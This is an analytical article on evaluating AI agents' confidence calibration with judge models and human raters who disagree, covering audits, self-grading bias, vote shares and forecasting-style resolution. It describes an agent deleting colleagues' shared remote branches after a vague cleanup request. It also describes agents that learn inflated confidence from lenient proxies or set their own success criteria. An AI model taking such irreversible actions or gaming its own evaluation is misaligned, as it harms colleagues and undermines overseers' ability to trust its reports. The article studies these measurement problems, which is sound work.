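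A poor judge can make the estimate worse than the audit alone. For the blocked changes in the running example, the 30 random exceptions estimate the agent's overall success rate to within 5.3 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on all 300 widens that margin to 5.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by weighting the verdicts according to how useful they are. Here the best weight is about 0.43, which narrows the margin to 4.8 points. If the judge were useless, the weight would fall to zero and the estimate would use only the audit.

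Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the predictions were made, but their basic method requires the audited cases to be chosen at random. If people check only changes that the judge failed, they will find many that it failed wrongly and none that it passed wrongly. In this example, the estimated success rate would then be 128%. The company also shouldn't measure the judge's errors on the same audited cases it used to adjust the judge's instructions.

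An audit also goes out of date. Suppose a new agent succeeds 75% of the time and the judge reports 79%. Adding the 1.5 points from the old audit gives 80%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 75%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. But if the new agent's mistakes are harder to spot and specificity drops from 0.70 to 0.50, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 83%, even though the true rate is still 75%. A fresh audit of the new agent's work would give the right rate in both cases, apart from sampling error.

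### One model in every role

Companies often use the same model, or closely related ones, to act, state confidence and grade the result. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) defines self-enhancement bias as a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had too little data to determine whether the bias existed. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes this bias in a statistical model that also corrects for a judge's severity and its preferences for answer length and position.

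Removing a judge's preference can make the judge less accurate if the preference is partly justified. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on machine-written summaries, where people rated longer ones higher. The correction reduced the judge's success in finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Similarly, a judge may favour its own model's code because the judge is biased or because the code is better, and true outcomes are needed to tell which.

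For calibration, mistakes that the judge shares with the agent are more dangerous than a general preference. Suppose an agent gives 100 changes a confidence of 0.95, and 70 of them work. The other 30 contain a kind of bug that the agent can't recognise. A judge built on the same model passes all 70 good changes and 25 of the bad ones, so the measured success rate is 95% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. If the judge catches 70% of failures across all the agent's work, the usual correction lowers the measured rate only to 93%, because it assumes the judge also caught 70% of these failures, when it caught only 5 of the 30. The company needs to measure the judge's errors separately for high-confidence changes.

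Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system with this structure in *Critic Experience Bank*. The same model chooses each action, estimates the probability that the action will advance the task, and labels the step as productive or unproductive after the run. Each label is the majority of five votes, and the system stores it with the earlier probability estimate. When the model proposes a new action, it is given the two productive and two unproductive past steps most similar to it before it estimates its confidence.

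On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on recorded web pages, the stored steps reduced GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.318 to 0.176. Zeng and colleagues measured this with fixed rules that count a step as productive if it matches the human annotator's choice. They then scored the same confidences against labels from a judge model, also GPT-5.4, which accepted reasonable alternatives.

| Acting model | Productive steps (rules) | Productive steps (judge) | ECE (rules) | ECE (judge) |
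|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 28% | 0.319 | 0.211 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 32% | 0.176 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-Next | 16% | 24% | 0.161 | 0.094 |

GPT-5.4's calibration error more than halved when the judge replaced the rules, though its confidences stayed the same. The error also fell for the other two agents, so a model grading its own work doesn't explain the whole pattern. A simpler explanation is that the agents were overconfident and the lenient judge counted more steps as productive. The rules are probably too strict, since they fail any valid step that the annotator didn't choose, so neither method gives the true error.

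Hindsight labels contain useful information. When Zeng and colleagues filled the store with the rule-based labels instead, ECE on Mind2Web fell to 0.169, so the hindsight labels had achieved 95% of the improvement that the rule-based labels did. On a set of phone tasks, they achieved 61%. The labelling model has access to how the run continued, which the model stating confidence did not.

But the labelling model has only the record of the run to go on. For web tasks, it is instructed to count a step as unproductive if the agent had to retry it, and it is given the agent's own reason for each step. If the agent makes a mistake, doesn't notice and carries on, the record contains a plausible reason for the step and no retry. Such steps may well be labelled productive, and the system will then present them as evidence that similar actions are safe.

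### What an agent learns from proxy labels

An agent trained on proxy labels with a proper score learns to predict those labels. With the judge that passes 95% of successes and 30% of failures, a change with a true probability p of success passes with probability 0.3 + 0.65p. The agent learns to state 0.625 for a change with an even chance of working and 0.365 for one with a 10% chance. If the judge's error rates are the same for all changes, the stated probabilities still rank the changes correctly, and an operator can recover the true probability by subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.65.

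The order can change if the proxy checks some kinds of work better than others. Suppose a company's tests check user interface changes perfectly but miss most billing faults.

| Kind of change | Really works | Passes the tests | Confidence the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Billing | 60% | 95% | 0.95 |

A gate that skips review when confidence is above 0.92 would send the interface changes to a reviewer and let the billing changes run. More training on the same tests would only reinforce these numbers. If people audited 50 randomly chosen billing changes, they would find that about 30 had worked, whereas a confidence of 0.95 implies 47 or 48.

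## Outcomes on which competent judges disagree

An audit can correct a judge model's errors only if the auditors' verdicts are right. But competent people often disagree about the same work. For example, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had previously merged.

Some of this disagreement comes from careless judging, some from missing information, and the rest from requests or standards that allow more than one answer. Better judges make fewer careless mistakes, and more evidence settles questions of fact, but neither can settle what an ambiguous request meant.

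### A request to clean up old branches

In an example from Anthropic's log of incidents with Claude, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the remote branches, which colleagues share, and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Suppose 20 engineers read the record of such a deletion and judge whether it succeeded.

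| Stage | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 12 | 8 |
| Two engineers notice that the branches were remote | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone learns that the branches held no unfinished work | 13 | 7 |

The last seven know everything the other 13 know, but they think the request didn't cover remote branches. Asking 2,000 engineers would give a more precise estimate of the 65% approval rate but wouldn't move it to 0% or 100%.

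The user can sometimes resolve the disagreement. If they had local branches in mind, the judges were missing that information. But a user who never thought about remote branches has no earlier intention about them to report, and their answer afterwards may depend on whether anyone lost work.

### How the label decides the verdict

Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.6 for each of 100 actions, and 60% of competent judges would call each one a success.

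| Label | Recorded success rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all judges | 100% | 40 points too low |
| Verdict of one judge picked at random | About 60% | About zero |
| Share of votes for success | 60% | Zero |
| Success only if all judges agree | 0% | 60 points too high |

With a majority vote, the measured success rate also depends on the size of the panel. If judges vote independently, a panel of three will call 65% of these actions successful, a panel of 25 will call 85% successful, and a panel of 101 will call 98% successful. Adding judges therefore makes the same agent look more underconfident.

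Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that ordinary calibration measures are unsuitable when people disagree about the right label. They consider a classifier whose probabilities exactly match the share of people who vote for each label on every item. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people disagree. To reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, its probabilities would have to differ from the actual vote shares.

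They tested this on about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had voted on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair from the wider dataset, the first sentence says a woman is crafting a design on a loom, and the second says she is sewing. The votes were 35 for "implies", 34 for "contradicts" and 31 for "neither". The table compares the classifier that has access to the votes with RoBERTa, a small language model.

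| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after recalibration | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact vote shares | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The last column gives the measure that Baan and colleagues propose, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between an item's stated probabilities and its vote shares. With only two labels, this is the gap between the stated confidence in success and the share of votes for success. Recalibration nearly eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the votes, and fewer predictions matched the votes almost exactly.

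### Objections to vote-share calibration

The classifier with an ECE of 0.25 really is underconfident that its top choice will match the majority. If each item were instead labeled with one randomly chosen vote, its ECE would be zero apart from sampling noise. The argument is therefore a good one against majority labels, but it doesn't show that the ECE formula is wrong.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) keeps the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) but replaces the share of successes in each confidence band with the average probabilistic label, such as a vote share. Leznik simulated a model whose confidence always equalled the true probability. When a cutoff turned the true probabilities into yes-or-no labels, the model's ECE stayed at about 0.115 whether there were 500 cases or 10,000. Leznik also claims that ECE favours overconfident models when the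 labels are real outcomes, but this conflicts with the paper's derivation, in which the ECE of a model with exact probabilities falls to zero as cases accumulate.

Averaging within bands can hide large errors. Suppose an agent states 0.6 for every action, but all judges approve each action in one half and 20% of judges approve each action in the other half. The average vote share is 60%, so Leznik's measure is zero, although the agent is wrong by 40 points on every action. The distance that Baan and colleagues use would be 0.4.

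However, using that distance requires many votes per action. With a single vote and a 60% chance of approval, an agent that states 0.6 has an expected distance of 0.48, while one that states 1 has 0.40, so the measure rewards exaggeration. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, but a share based on few votes is still imprecise. With 20 votes and a true share of 60%, the observed share has a 95% range of about 21 points on either side.

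Baan and colleagues acknowledge that votes can include noise and that a pool of voters may contain distinct groups. If 95% of product engineers and 25% of security engineers approve an action, the approval rate in a pool with equal numbers of each is 60%. An agent that states 0.6 is off by 35 percentage points for each group.

Vote shares are also the wrong target when the question has a factual answer. If 60% of judges approve a deletion because they overlooked unfinished work on the branch, an agent that learns to state 0.6 is predicting how often judges make that mistake.

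### Carrying disagreement into the result

Most companies can't collect 100 votes per action, so they won't know the vote shares exactly. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, show how to account for this uncertainty when measuring accuracy. They studied classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions based on three photographs of a patient's skin. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses for each case. The usual evaluation gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, then treats the condition with the most points as the truth.

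Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities over the conditions, all plausible given the rankings. The most likely condition for each case can change between draws, so a classifier's accuracy varies too. Together, the draws give a distribution of labels for each case and a distribution of accuracy for each classifier.

In one case, the leading candidates were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier's top three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, and contained the most likely condition in 70% of the draws. Another classifier's top three included both, and contained the most likely condition in every draw. Under a second statistical model, the figures were 52% for the first classifier and 99% for the other.

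In at least a quarter of the cases, the most likely condition was seriously uncertain. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the best and worst draws of the labels, and evaluating it with fixed labels typically overestimated its accuracy. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk helped on average, but the risk level remained uncertain for many patients.

These results depend on how much the analyst trusts the dermatologists. If the analyst trusts them completely, every label is certain, even when the dermatologists disagreed. Stutz and colleagues had no good way to measure the right amount of trust, so they reported results for a range of trust levels. It is also hard to tell from the rankings whether dermatologists disagreed because someone was careless or because the photographs showed too little. More dermatologists or better training would help with carelessness,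 but a patient whose photographs show too little may need a biopsy.

### When a judge would accept either answer

The voting form can also create disagreement, because a judge who considers both "success" and "failure" defensible usually has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate the effect of this forced choice from careless errors and real differences in interpretation. They suggest collecting response sets, in which judges mark every answer they find reasonable.

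Suppose 100 judges review the branch deletion. Thirty accept only "success", 20 accept only "failure", and 50 accept either. If 30 of those 50 pick "success", the majority label is "success", by 60 to 40. If the company asks judges to be strict when in doubt, and only 10 of the 50 pick "success", the majority label becomes "failure", by 60 to 40, although no judge has changed their mind about which answers are reasonable.

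Forcing people to choose one label can also lead a company to pick the wrong judge model. Suppose people agree that 70 of 100 changes have one right label and that either label is defensible for the other 30. When forced to choose, they label those 30 as successes.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 70 clear changes | 0 | 10 |
| Label for the other 30 | Failure | Success |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 70% | 90% |
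| Share of labels that people find reasonable | 100% | 90% |

A company that compares the models with forced choices will pick Y, which makes ten real errors, over X, which makes none. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual validation method performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

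A company that needs a single label for each action must also decide how much dissent to accept. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. Suppose that 40 of the 630 successes in the running example each have the approval of only 60% of judges, and that judges agree about all the other changes. The success rate among the 700 changes that ran is then 90% if success requires approval by half the judges, 84% if it requires approval by 80% of them, and 88% if the vote shares are averaged. The company can't determine which of these figures to use by auditing more changes.

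### How forecasters settle unclear questions

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have to decide whether an event happened, even if its description turns out to be unclear. Organisers therefore write resolution criteria in advance, which define the event and often name the source that will settle it, such as an official statistic. They may also name an arbiter for cases the criteria don't cover. If no fair ruling is possible, organisers can annul the question, which usually means leaving it out of the scores or returning traders' stakes.

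An arbiter provides a definite label but also changes the event being forecast. If a company lets one senior engineer settle every dispute, and that engineer always counts deleting remote branches as a failure, the calibrated confidence that such a deletion will be labeled a success is 0, even if 60% of engineers would approve of it.

Annulment can bias the record because disputes often depend on the result. Suppose an agent deletes some remote branches after a vague request and states a confidence of 0.6. If nobody misses the branches, the company gets no complaint and records a success. If a colleague loses work, the user says the agent went too far, the agent's developer replies that the request didn't exclude remote branches, and the arbiter annuls the case. The company therefore scores this forecast only when it records a success, so an agent trained on such scores would do best to state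 a confidence of 1.

If the same thing happens ten times and colleagues lose work in four cases, excluding those four will leave a record of six successes out of six, and the agent will look underconfident by 40 points. Recording the disputed cases as unknown would give a success rate between 60% and 100%, which is imprecise but doesn't hide the disputes.

The company could instead exclude every case with a vague request from scoring, whatever the result. This removes the bias from the scores for clear requests but leaves no evidence about vague ones. If 900 clear requests succeed 90% of the time and 100 vague ones succeed 50% of the time, the record will show a 90% success rate. That is only 4 points above the overall rate of 86%, but 40 points above the rate for vague requests.

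### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented, never get an answer. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and scoring each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should do best by trying to work out the true answer.

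To test this idea, the researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities whose values would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups with different rules for winning prizes. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better.

| What could win a prize | Median error |
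|---|---|
| Being close to the actual result | −0.53 |
| Being close to the forecasts of an expert panel | −0.52 |
| Luck alone (control group) | −0.34 |

The first two results are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the people rewarded for the actual result did slightly better, scoring −0.61 against −0.51.

This is good evidence that people can be accurate when they are trying to match experts, but it doesn't test the circular part of reciprocal scoring, because the panel's 17 forecasters, who had excellent records, won prizes based on the actual results. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters did predict each other, on how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe the true answers to those questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*,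 by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, also recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain how rewarding people for agreeing can reward them for doing little work. Suppose three people win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could agree on 500 million after careful research, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero without doing any work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the answer is stable. The two lazier answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research and expects careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

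But careful people can still share an error. Suppose two teams of engineers estimate the chance that a deletion will succeed, and both rely on a guide that wrongly says the company backs up every remote branch. They all state 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, and all get perfect reciprocal scores. An engineer who discovers the mistake and states 0.5 gets a squared error of 0.16 against the other team's 0.9.

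The researchers address the problem of private information by using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A large team helps much less if a company replaces the people with 50 copies of one judge model.

### Fixing the criteria before the action

A company can prevent many disputes by deciding what counts as success before the agent acts. In the branch example, the user might approve the instruction "delete local branches merged more than 90 days ago and leave remote ones alone". Deleting a remote branch is then a failure, however many engineers would have accepted it. This fixes which event the agent's confidence refers to and prevents anyone from choosing a standard after seeing the result. Often the agent only needs to ask whether the user means local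 or remote branches, which is far less trouble than an irreversible mistake.

Written criteria leave out whatever their author didn't think of. An agent might meet the criteria by deleting only old, merged, local branches and still break a script that used one of them. Meeting the criteria is still a proxy for satisfying the user, so the company needs to ask users about a random sample of jobs, including ones that met every criterion.

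Some work, such as making a report clearer, is also hard to specify in advance. If the company scores only jobs with firm criteria, it leaves out much of this work, just as it would by annulling those cases later. It could instead collect response sets from several judges for these jobs and report the results separately.

An agent that writes its own success criteria could define success as the command finishing without an error, and then be both highly confident and perfectly calibrated. The user should therefore approve the criteria before the agent states its confidence.
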